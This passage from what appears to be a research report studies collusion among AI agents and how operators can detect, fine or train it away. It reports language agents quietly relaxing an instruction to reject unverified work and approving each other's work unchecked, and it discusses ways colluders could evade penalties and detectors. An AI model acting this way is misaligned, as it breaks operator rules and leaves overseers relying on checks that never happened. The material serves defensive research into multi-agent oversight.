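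In the majority game, random naming allows a pair to gain 1/2 each. The fixed pact between A and B is worse by this measure. If A and C switch to naming each other, A gains nothing and C gains 3/2, an average of 3/4. Strong equilibrium gave the opposite result, with the pact passing the test and random naming failing it. The minimum average gain is 1/2, because payoffs always sum to zero and any pair can secure 1 between them.

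Random naming reaches this minimum, but so does a scheme in which a shared signal picks one of the three possible pacts each round with equal probability. Under that scheme, every player's expected payoff is 0, although one player loses 1 each round. An experimenter therefore can't use the minimum average-strong equilibrium to tell whether agents are colluding, only to measure how much temptation remains in the most stable arrangement. Applying the same maximum to the agents' observed behaviour would show how vulnerable that behaviour is to a coalition.

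Finding this equilibrium is hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. Liu and colleagues make it manageable when few players affect one another. They draw a graph that links two players if both influence the same player's payoff. The main part of the computation then grows as $A^{w+1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree.

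If ten agents stand in a line with four actions each, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the next agent's, the treewidth is 1 and this factor is $4^2 = 16$. If every agent affects every other, the treewidth is 9 and the factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. Sellers who compete for the same customers are an example of the second case.

The running time also grows with the number of coalitions on the analyst's list. Fifty agents have 1,225 pairs but more than $10^{15}$ coalitions, so checking them all is infeasible even when interaction is sparse. In their larger tests, Liu and colleagues considered coalitions of at most two players. They found that under standard learning algorithms, the largest gain available to a coalition increased with the number of players. They tested simple games with known payoffs, not language agents.

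Sparse interaction can also shorten the list of coalitions to test in a replacement experiment. In a one-round game, a set of agents can have a non-zero dividend only if some player's payoff depends on all of them. For the ten agents in a line, this leaves nine neighbouring pairs instead of 1,013 coalitions. The shortcut fails over many rounds if agents respond to one another, because an agent can then influence others further down the line.

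### Copies that agree without an agreement

All these methods can mistake a shared habit for coordination. Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of one model often make the same choice without communicating. Interaction can strengthen such habits until a whole group acts alike.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told to bring the whole group into agreement. To study large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

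Almost every group settled on one word, and the choice of word was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", groups of three settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent with ten agents, 98.1 per cent with 100 and effectively 100 per cent with 1,000. Two groups of 100 that had never met would therefore choose the same word about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for two groups of three. An investigator who saw the larger groups make the same choice might easily suspect a common plan.

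The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. A baseline from single agents or small groups may therefore be wrong for a larger group. Flint and colleagues did not study collusion, but they argue that researchers can no longer assume group size has little effect on it.

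Larger groups don't always agree more easily. In an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, each agent saw everyone else's current choice between two arbitrary options and then chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

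$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big],$$

where $m$ is the share of agents favouring the first option minus the share favouring the second, and $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 70 per cent favour the first option and $\beta = 2$, the next agent will choose it about 83 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0$, it would choose at random.

For most models, $\beta$ fell once groups became large enough. Agreement became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the results do not show that the agents intended to cooperate.

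Other experiments show different effects of size. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that conformity among GPT-4o-mini agents stayed between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10 to 40. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The monopoly price may also change with the number of sellers, so these percentages are not collusion indices. Because the effect of size differs so much between experiments, the safest baseline is a group of the same size doing the same task.

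### When the cause has gone

A group can also get stuck with a choice that its members would not normally make. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added a bias $h$ towards one of two options to the majority-following formula, so that $\beta m$ becomes $\beta(m + h)$. If $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the agents lean towards that option. But if nearly everyone in a large group starts out favouring the other, about 97 per cent can keep choosing it, because each agent follows the majority formed by the others.

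De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs had a bias weak enough for the group to get stuck. In one run, they added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents were removed. On another pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The paper refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50.

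An experimenter who cuts a private channel halfway through a run and sees no change might conclude that the channel had no effect, when it had already pushed the group into a state that maintains itself. The control run should therefore omit the channel from the start, and the experimenter should vary the agents' opening choices.

### Separating a pact from a shared habit

Each control removes one possible cause, so it is best to use several.

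| Control | What a fall in the gain suggests | Why the gain might remain without a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same group from the start without private messages | The members needed to communicate | The agents share a habit |
| Replace one suspect with a fresh copy that has no history with the others | The members relied on what had passed between them | The copy has the same habit |
| Mix different models | The gain depended on similar agents | Different models learned the same habit, or one follows another |

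The gain can also remain despite a pact, for example if a fresh copy quickly makes a new agreement. A fall can be misleading too, because honest teammates may duplicate work without private messages, and a fresh copy may do worse because it lacks useful facts about the task. Putting an honest group through the same change would show how much of the fall has such ordinary causes.

Some reshuffling tests can use records from existing runs. Riedl shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. He also shuffled identities to test whether a pattern depended on particular agents. Both tests need care with small samples because chance inflates estimates of shared information, especially for trios, which have more combinations to count than pairs. Riedl reduced this bias by sorting guesses into two categories,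 then corrected for what remained.

Keppo and colleagues show why mixing models is an imperfect control. Pairing a patient language agent with a Q-learning seller cut the price increase from 22 per cent to between 2 and 8 per cent, but pairing a model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion left the increase at 21 per cent. Their difference in ability made the larger model the leader and the smaller one the follower. The experiment held patience fixed in that comparison. When it paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one, the increase fell to 10 per cent. An experimenter who changes the model should therefore keep the goal, the time horizon and the available information the same.

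### A workable procedure

The procedure below is this report's own combination of existing methods. Researchers have tried several of the steps on language agents, but no study cited here tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Tested on language agents? |
|---|---|
| 1. Before any runs, state the payoffs, the possible victims, the baseline and the outsiders' behaviour | Partly: studies with known colluders state a baseline, but none covers every outsider grouping |
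| 2. Run a baseline with the same models, task and group size, but no private channel | Yes, by Nakamura and colleagues for chosen pairs |
| 3. Search about 90 episodes for suspicious pairs and trios, and for larger groups if the number of agents allows | Partly: Riedl tested trios for coordination, but the pair scores come from poker programs |
| 4. Carry forward ten suspects, leaving out groups that only add members to a smaller suspect, and test them in about 47 fresh episodes | Not as a search over coalitions |
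| 5. For any coalition that passes, replace its members one at a time and calculate the interaction | No: experiments gave or withheld collusion tools for whole pairs |
| 6. Cut communication, reshuffle partners and mix models | Separately: Nakamura and colleagues varied the private channel, Riedl reshuffled records and Keppo and colleagues mixed sellers |
| 7. Repeat the main comparison with outsiders who can respond or form their own coalition | Responding outsiders, yes; planned outsider coalitions, no |

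The episode counts assume a known baseline and a gain of half a standard deviation. Detecting a gain half that size would take four times as many episodes. If no coalition passes, the experimenter should report the smallest gain that the test had a good chance of detecting, and list the coalitions and outsider groupings that the search left out.

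## How large must a penalty be, and who should pay it?

Once an operator can detect collusion some of the time, it can try to make collusion unprofitable. Suppose each member gains $g$ per round, the operator catches a colluder with probability $p$, and a colluder that is caught pays a fine $F$ but keeps the gain. Collusion then costs more than it brings in, on average, if

$$pF > g.$$

In the three-person majority game, A and B gain 0.5 each from their pact. If the operator catches them in one round out of five, the fine must exceed 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, or five times the gain. If the operator also takes back the gain whenever it catches them, a fine of just over 2 is enough.

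The required fine rises quickly as detection becomes less likely. With a detection probability of 1 per cent, it would have to exceed 50. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) explains that American courts in practice expect evidence that firms communicated, and unusual prices alone are rarely enough. Agents that collude without exchanging messages might therefore face a detection probability close to zero, in which case no realistic fine would deter them.

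The condition also assumes that the agent has information about the fine and acts to raise its average payoff. A language agent can't respond to fines if it has no memory of past ones and its prompt doesn't mention them. The next section covers penalties for language agents in a joint-verification task.

### What innocent agents pay

Let $q$ be the probability that the operator wrongly fines an innocent agent in a given round. Honest agents now pay $qF$ on average, so colluding adds only $(p-q)F$ to an agent's expected fines. To deter collusion, the operator needs

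$$F > \frac{g}{p-q},$$

and each innocent agent then pays at least $gq/(p-q)$ per round. The table shows the result for a gain of 1/2 and a detection probability of 20 per cent.

| False-accusation rate | Fine must exceed | Average cost to an innocent agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.33 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 10.00 | 1.50 |

At a false-accusation rate of 10 per cent, each innocent agent loses as much as a colluder would have gained. Searching many possible coalitions raises this rate unless the operator corrects for the number of tests.

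Penalties especially threaten honest cooperation that looks like collusion. Suppose two agents gain 0.1 each by agreeing not to duplicate each other's work, and the monitor mistakes 5 per cent of such agreements for collusion. Even a fine of 2.5 each reduces each agent's payoff by 0.125 on average, which is more than the gain, so they would do better to stop cooperating. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid warn of such chilling effects in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026).

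Most of the fines may also go to innocent agents. If 50 out of 1,000 pairs collude, an operator that detects 20 per cent of colluding pairs and falsely accuses 5 per cent of innocent pairs will fine 10 guilty pairs and about 48 innocent ones.

The operator can reduce this problem by requiring stronger evidence and charging a larger fine. Suppose a stricter standard halves the detection rate to 10 per cent but cuts false accusations from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The fine must then exceed 5.26 instead of 3.33, but an innocent agent pays on average 0.03 per round instead of 0.17. The burden on innocent agents depends on the ratio of false accusations to correct ones, so a test that detects less collusion can be better if it makes proportionally fewer false accusations. This works only if agents can afford the larger fine.

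### Why fining one member may not work

Suppose the operator can prove A's part in the pact but not B's, so it fines only A. A fine of 3 has an expected cost of 0.6, which is more than A's gain of 0.5, so A would drop out if it had to bear the cost alone. But B also gains 0.5 and isn't fined. If B gives A 0.2 per round, A is left with 0.1 and B with 0.3, and both still prefer to collude.

To prevent this, the expected fine on A must exceed the pair's joint gain of 1, which means a fine above 5. More generally, if $F_i$ is the fine on member $i$ and $G(S)$ is the coalition gain, the operator needs

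$$p \sum_{i \in S} F_i > G(S).$$

If this holds, at least one member loses on average, however the members divide the money. Fining every member spreads the penalty among them, but a fine on only one member must outweigh the whole coalition's gains. If ten members gain 1/2 each, the fine on a single member would have to exceed 25.

Language agents may be able to compensate each other with favours instead of money. A colluder could let its partner win a few extra bluffs in Liar's Bar, or take a heavy job next time in the job game. An operator who blocks payments between agents would not stop these favours.

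Compensation depends on trust, because B might refuse to pay once A has been fined. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how colluders could solve this problem. The group requires each member to post collateral before joining. A member that reports the others loses its collateral, and the group can use the money to compensate members that have paid fines.

### Does a larger cartel break up on its own?

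A cartel member can often earn more by breaking the agreement, which may cause cartels with many members to collapse without a fine. This is less likely when play is repeated, because the other members can punish the one that left.

In the Cournot market described earlier, the price minus the unit cost is $1-Q$, where $Q$ is total output. Suppose all $n$ sellers form a cartel and agree that if anyone breaks the agreement, they will compete forever after. Each seller's profit per round is

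- $1/(4n)$ while the cartel lasts
- $\left(\frac{n+1}{4n}\right)^2$ in the round when it breaks the agreement and the others don't
- $1/(n+1)^2$ when they all compete.

Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which is how much a seller values a point in the next round compared with a point now. A seller has no reason to break the agreement if

$$\frac{1}{4n} \ge (1-\delta)\left(\frac{n+1}{4n}\right)^2 + \delta\,\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \frac{(n+1)^2}{(n+1)^2+4n}.$$

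With three sellers, for example, a seller that breaks the agreement earns 1/9 instead of 1/12 in that round, a gain of 1/36. In every later round it earns 1/16 instead of 1/12, a loss of 1/48. The future losses match or outweigh the gain if $\delta$ is at least 4/7.

| Sellers | Profit in the cartel | Profit from breaking it | Profit under competition | Lowest δ that holds the cartel together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
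| 2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 |

Members of a larger cartel need to be only slightly more patient. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round will follow. In that case, two sellers need a game with an expected length of 2.1 rounds, five need 2.8 and ten need 4. With an expected length of 50 rounds, a cartel of up to 193 sellers could in theory hold together. Having many sellers is therefore, on its own, weak protection against collusion among agents that meet repeatedly.

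A fine makes a cartel harder to sustain even if it is too small to meet the deterrence condition. Suppose each of three sellers pays an average fine of 0.01 in every round of the cartel, and a seller that breaks the agreement stops paying. The lowest discount factor at which the cartel can hold then rises from 0.57 to 0.78. It reaches 1 when the average fine is 1/48, which equals each member's gain from the cartel per round. A fine that meets the deterrence condition would therefore stop even perfectly patient agents, and a smaller one may be enough for agents with short horizons.

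### Messages and copies of one model

The formula leaves out most of the practical difficulties of running a large cartel. Sellers have to settle on a joint plan, notice when someone breaks it and agree on a response. Chassang and Ortner suggest that human firms rarely manage tacit collusion because failed attempts are costly, and they cite experiments in which communication helped people cooperate. Language agents with a message channel can propose a plan to everyone at once and discuss a suspicious price immediately, so adding more sellers may do less to prevent collusion than it does among people.

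Messages could also weaken a cartel. If sellers can talk after one of them breaks the agreement, they may decide to forgive the breach and resume colluding, since permanent competition hurts them all. A seller that expects to be forgiven has less to lose by cheating.

The formula assumes that one seller can break the agreement while the others keep to it. That assumption may fail if three sellers are copies of one model and each expects the others to reason as it does. A single seller that breaks the agreement produces 1/3, but if all three do so, they produce 1 in total, the price falls to cost and no seller makes a profit. Copies that expect this outcome will see no benefit in breaking the agreement, even if they don't care about the future.

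It is uncertain how much this matters for current agents. In the two-player experiments by Sinishaw and colleagues, copies often predicted each other well, but the smaller models did poorly in teams. In the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices were much closer to the competitive level with four or five sellers than with two or three, even though the sellers were patient. Coordination may therefore have been a bigger obstacle to collusion than the temptation to defect. If so, better models or a message channel could remove much of the protection that larger groups provide.

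### Fining the agent, the group or the company

Collusion is hard to trace to a particular agent, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. Investigators can often trace a human cartel's decision to a person, but with AI agents it is hard to tell which weights or training episodes produced the behaviour, and whether an agent meant to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by accident. Idowu and colleagues worry that fines could be arbitrary, or could punish companies for behaviour they never programmed.

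One response is to fine everyone in a group where collusion has occurred. An operator who knows that two of four agents colluded, but not which two, can deter them by fining each of the four more than 2.5. Side payments don't help the colluders because each of them pays the fine. If the fine fails to deter them, though, the two agents who didn't collude also pay it, on top of the harm they suffered from the collusion.

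A group fine gives agents outside a cartel a reason to help the operator. In the price-setting market with three sellers, C earned an extra 0.06 per round because of A and B's cartel, so C would normally not report it. If C expected to lose more than that through a group fine, it would be better off if the cartel ended.

Another response is to penalise the behaviour itself, which requires no proof of an agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and co-authors of competing platforms run by Q-learning. A penalty applied whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. However, such a rule could also penalise an honest seller that charges more because its costs are higher. The penalty also acted directly on the formula by which the platforms learned, and a deployed language agent has no such formula.

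For agents that earn no money, the penalty can be a lower score, the loss of a tool or channel, or exclusion from future rounds. If an agent expects a payoff of 0.3 per round, excluding it for ten rounds penalises it about as much as a fine of 3. Exclusion has less effect if the company behind the agent can change it slightly and re-enter it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues describe this as a problem of identity persistence.

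Requiring a deposit on entry reduces this problem. An agent that can abandon its identity and lose only 1 point will treat any larger fine as a fine of 1, so in the majority game the operator would have to catch colluders more than half the time. With a deposit of more than 2.5 points, the original detection rate of 20 per cent is enough to deter collusion.

In many deployments, the best party to fine is probably the company that runs the agent. It can pay, it usually outlasts any version of the agent, and it can change the prompt or the model. A fine gives the company a reason to prevent further collusion even if it didn't intend the collusion it was fined for. But if the company has no way to predict collusion, it can't easily prevent it, and the fine mostly discourages it from using agents at all.

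### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Leniency can help when the operator's own detection rate is low, because every member knows about the pact and can report it.

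Suppose A and B collude in the majority game, the fine is only 2, the detection rate is 20 per cent and they resume their pact after a fine. Each gains 0.5 per round from colluding and loses 0.4 in expected fines, so the fine doesn't deter them. Suppose also that the first to report keeps its gain from that round, pays no fine and receives a reward $R$, while its partner pays 2 and the pact ends. If A expects B to stay silent, then with a discount factor of 0.9, staying silent is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to A and reporting is worth $0.5 + R$, so A will report only if $R$ exceeds 0.5. If A expects B to report, A should try to report first even without a reward, since it would otherwise pay the fine for certain.

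The reward $R$ can also be too large. A and B could collude, have one of them report, and share the proceeds. Together they would get $1 + R - 2$, which is positive if $R$ is above 1, so the operator must set the reward between 0.5 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.98, silence is worth 5 and a member would report only for a reward above 4.5, so no reward satisfies both requirements. Raising the fine to 2.4 solves this, because silence is then worth only 1 again and the pair can't profit from a staged report unless the reward is above 1.4.

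Idowu and colleagues mention that agents might take turns reporting to collect rewards, and that the future value of a long-lasting pact might outweigh a single payment for reporting it. They also point out that an agent can report only what it recognises, so sellers that have drifted into high prices without any agreement may have nothing to confess.

*Breaking the Secret* proposes a reporting system for embodied agents, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, which the system can use to reward reporters. An agent also pays a refundable deposit with each report and loses it if the report is false. To protect reporters from retaliation, the system uses ring signatures, which prove that a group member sent a report without revealing which one.

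In simulations and tests with physical machines, this system induced colluders to report and brought performance close to that of a group without collusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues present it as an alternative to resource-intensive detection. It seems to be only a partial alternative, because someone still has to decide which reports are valid. A private message can be enough evidence to decide, but a claim that two robots moved suspiciously may be as hard to check as the original behaviour. The deposit also discourages honest reporters who lack proof.

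### Removing the gain

An operator can change the rules so that agents no longer gain from colluding, instead of punishing them for it. The European Commission did this with container shipping companies, which had publicly announced future price increases. Idowu and colleagues note that the Commission imposed no fine but made the companies stop publishing non-binding price plans, which left each less certain of what the others would do.

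Foxabbott and colleagues studied such changes for learning agents. They report theoretical results, as well as experiments in which three interventions were effective. Two years later, Hammond et al. found few studies on detecting AI collusion and even fewer on mitigating it.

Their definition of collusion suggests that an intervention can prevent weak collusion by ensuring that at least one would-be colluder doesn't gain, or that the others don't lose. In the job game, the operator could award 2 extra points for each heavy job. Every job would then be worth 4 points after effort, so A and B would have no reason to seize the light ones. An intervention against strong collusion has to do less, because it only needs to make the pact unstable. Letting two agents share a light job does this, but A and B may still profit until C reacts.

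Both changes have drawbacks. The extra pay adds 4 points per round, and sharing a light job leaves a heavy one undone. The operator also has to know the game well enough to see where the gain comes from.

A platform might instead learn rules by trial and error. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on E-Commerce Platforms*, Mibuari, Brero and colleagues trained a platform to choose which sellers to feature in its buy box, the prominent spot where customers can order directly. The learned rules prevented collusion by sellers that used reinforcement learning, without reducing consumers' choice. The sellers were not language agents, which might respond to a new rule in ways that did not occur in training.

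Operators can also target the punishment that keeps a cartel together. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) models collusion as a "simple penal code", which specifies one path of play for normal times and a punishment path for each player that might deviate. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee under which the operator makes up the revenue a seller loses if it cuts its price first and its rivals retaliate.

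In the Cournot cartel of three, a guarantee of this kind would raise the profit of the seller that broke the agreement from 1/16 back to 1/12 for as long as the others punished it. The seller would keep its one-off gain of 1/36 and lose nothing later, so it would break the agreement however patient it was. If all the sellers expect this, the cartel never forms and the operator pays nothing. The guarantee won't help if high prices don't depend on retaliation, as in Courthoud's market where the sellers could not see each other's prices.

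| Remedy | What the operator needs to know | How colluders might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on one member | That this member colluded | The others compensate it |
| Fine on the whole group | That somebody in the group colluded | They hide the collusion entirely |
| Leniency | Whether a report is true | They demand collateral or stage reports |
| Change to the game | Where the gain comes from | They find another source of gain |

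If the operator controls the rules and understands the game, removing the gain from collusion seems the best first step, because it doesn't require accusing anyone. Fines and leniency are more useful when the operator can't change the rules without spoiling the task.

### A market with public rules and fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language agents respond to an enforced system of rules. They based the experiment on the study by Lin and co-authors in which agents divided up products. Two firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit.

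There were three conditions. Under the first, the firms had no rules. Under the second, each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, but nobody enforced it. Under the third, a program watched the firms' public output for signs such as synchronised changes or specialisation in one product. A second program then moved firms up a ladder of sanctions:

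1. a warning
2. a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200
3. suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds.

Every round, each firm read a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover. Firms that stopped specialising could earn credits that lowered their fines.

The researchers paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with each of the others, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade depended on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

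| Result over 90 runs per condition | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the mean grade in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, although the grade for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a prohibition without consequences doesn't bind agents that are trying to maximise profit.

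The fines were roughly the right size. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same deterrence condition as above, but replace the fine with the expected loss from all sanctions. If each firm had a monopoly on its cheaper product, it would earn $1,800 per round, compared with $1,444 under competition, so collusion could bring in an extra $356. A fine of 35 per cent would take $630 and deter collusion if the detection rate were above 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a rate above 20 per cent would be enough. But an innocent firm fined 35 per cent would lose about $505, more than a colluder could gain. The researchers set the detector to avoid false alarms but don't report how often it flagged competitive firms.

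The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. Deterrence would have left few fines, so the system seems to have worked more by correcting firms after they broke the rules.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. The notices included an instruction to diversify across products, and the researchers measured success largely by whether firms did so. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show whether the fines added to the effect. Agents might also learn to stay just below the detector's thresholds, a risk Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

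The profit figures also leave it unclear whether the firms were colluding at all. With these costs and the demand formula, two competing firms would earn about $2,889 per round between them. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for firms without rules, but this is the profit from a whole run divided by the one-round benchmark, minus 1, so it doesn't show that profits were above the competitive level. Unless the runs were shorter than 28 rounds, the firms earned less than competitors would have. The games in the original study by Lin and co-authors lasted 50 rounds, and the agents often produced too much to earn monopoly profits. The experiment is good evidence that enforced rules can reduce market division, but weaker evidence that they reduce collusion as measured by payoffs.

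The study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also avoids the hardest parts of setting a penalty, because it has only two firms and they cannot exchange messages. The system never had to identify which two of three firms had a pact, and no firm could compensate another for its fines. In a market with three firms and three products, two firms might agree to take one product each, leaving the third firm no choice but to specialise in the remaining one. A system that detects collusion by looking for specialisation could then fine all three. The paper lists larger markets and communication between firms as next steps.

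## Can language agents be trained or induced to stop colluding?

A developer could train a model not to collude, and an operator could try to break up a colluding pair by replacing one agent or erasing its memory. Unlike fines, reporting schemes and rule changes, these approaches change the agents themselves. Most of the evidence on both comes from a task that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang introduced in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026).

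### Two agents that check each other's work

A run has ten episodes, and each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and gets a log of its tool calls.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether its verdict was right, then writes a private note that stays in its memory.

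An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. But each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, while a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000. Since the complete log never arrives, the agent must always reject.

The reward favours accepting a partner's work because that work is usually right. Each agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is correct and another 10 if its partner's verdict is. If the partner's work is right with probability $p$, accepting it earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that agents running Qwen3.6-27B got 87 per cent of their tasks right, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

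Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at some point in 93.6 per cent of runs. The table shows results that Luo, Fu and colleagues calculated from the original records for ten of the 50 task sequences. Collusion "lasted" if both agents accepted by the sixth episode and failed to do so at most once afterwards.

| Model | Episodes with collusion | Runs with any collusion | Runs where it lasted |
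|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 10% |

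Being good at the tasks didn't prevent collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success, at 91.5 per cent, and was among the models that colluded most.

Collusion could begin with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule to reject work that lacks a raw log. In one run, an agent rejected correct work, learned its verdict was wrong, and eventually wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted, and the next feedback marked that verdict correct. In the original records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log.

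### Should this count as collusion?

An agent can follow the rule only by always rejecting. The prompt tells agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so an agent that accepts without the log is breaking its instructions. If the operator considers such acceptances harmful, they meet Rose and colleagues' definition.

It is less clear that anyone is worse off. An agent that rejects everything is wrong 87 per cent of the time and one that accepts everything 13 per cent, so always rejecting is better for the operator only if accepting bad work costs at least 6.7 times as much as rejecting good work. That might be true of a security review but probably not of routine work. There is also no third player to lose, so mutual acceptance is weakly collusive only if the operator or a customer counts as a victim.

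The agents may not have an agreement either. An agent's best verdict doesn't depend on what its partner does, so each could learn to accept independently. Luo, Fu and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one that had learned to reject. The partner's rejections made little difference to the untrained agent, which accepted without the log in 69 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent when paired with another untrained agent.

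*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) also tested whether colluders would protect each other. An auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and if the agent truthfully answered "no", its partner lost 10 points. GPT-6-Luna agents told the truth in all 60 cases, but this was a small pilot and those agents had formed no explicit agreements.

Mutual acceptance therefore looks more like a shared bad habit than a cartel. It still matters for oversight, because an operator who relies on agents to review each other would get approvals for work that nobody had checked. Cahyono reasonably treats the first acceptances as an understandable adaptation to the rule, and sees the problem as their continuing after circumstances change.

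### Why a penalty for harm stops working

An obvious way to train agents not to accept blindly is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ if the agent accepted work that turned out to be wrong. Without the log, the average rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p.$$

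Accepting is better if

$$p > \frac{2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

| How often the partner is right | Penalty needed to make rejecting better |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow as agents become more competent, because it applies only when the accepted work was wrong, and that happens less often. This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with $1-p$ as the probability of detection and $4p-2$ as the gain. Luo, Fu and colleagues add that the right penalty changes during training, and that a very large one lets a few rare events dominate what the model learns.

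If $\lambda$ reflects the actual harm of accepting bad work, though, an agent that accepts a very reliable partner's work is doing what the operator should want. The result shows that a penalty for harm doesn't enforce the evidence rule, but not that the rule is worth enforcing at every level of competence. The case for enforcing it is stronger if the operator doesn't know how reliable the partner is or worries that the partner might be deceptive.

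### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

PROVE penalises the act of accepting without evidence, whether or not the work turns out to be right.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better by 1 point, however competent the partner is, but once the log arrives, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without checking. A program, not a language model, decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character stretches and checking that at least 99 per cent of them appear word for word in the partner's messages.

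The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same task. Luo, Fu and colleagues ran each task sequence four times and compared each verdict with the same agent's verdicts in the same episode of the other runs. If no log arrived and the agent rejected in three runs and accepted in one, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each rejection would score (0 + 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 0.58 and the acceptance would score −1.73, so training would make rejection more likely and acceptance less likely. If the agent gave the same verdict in all four runs, each would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

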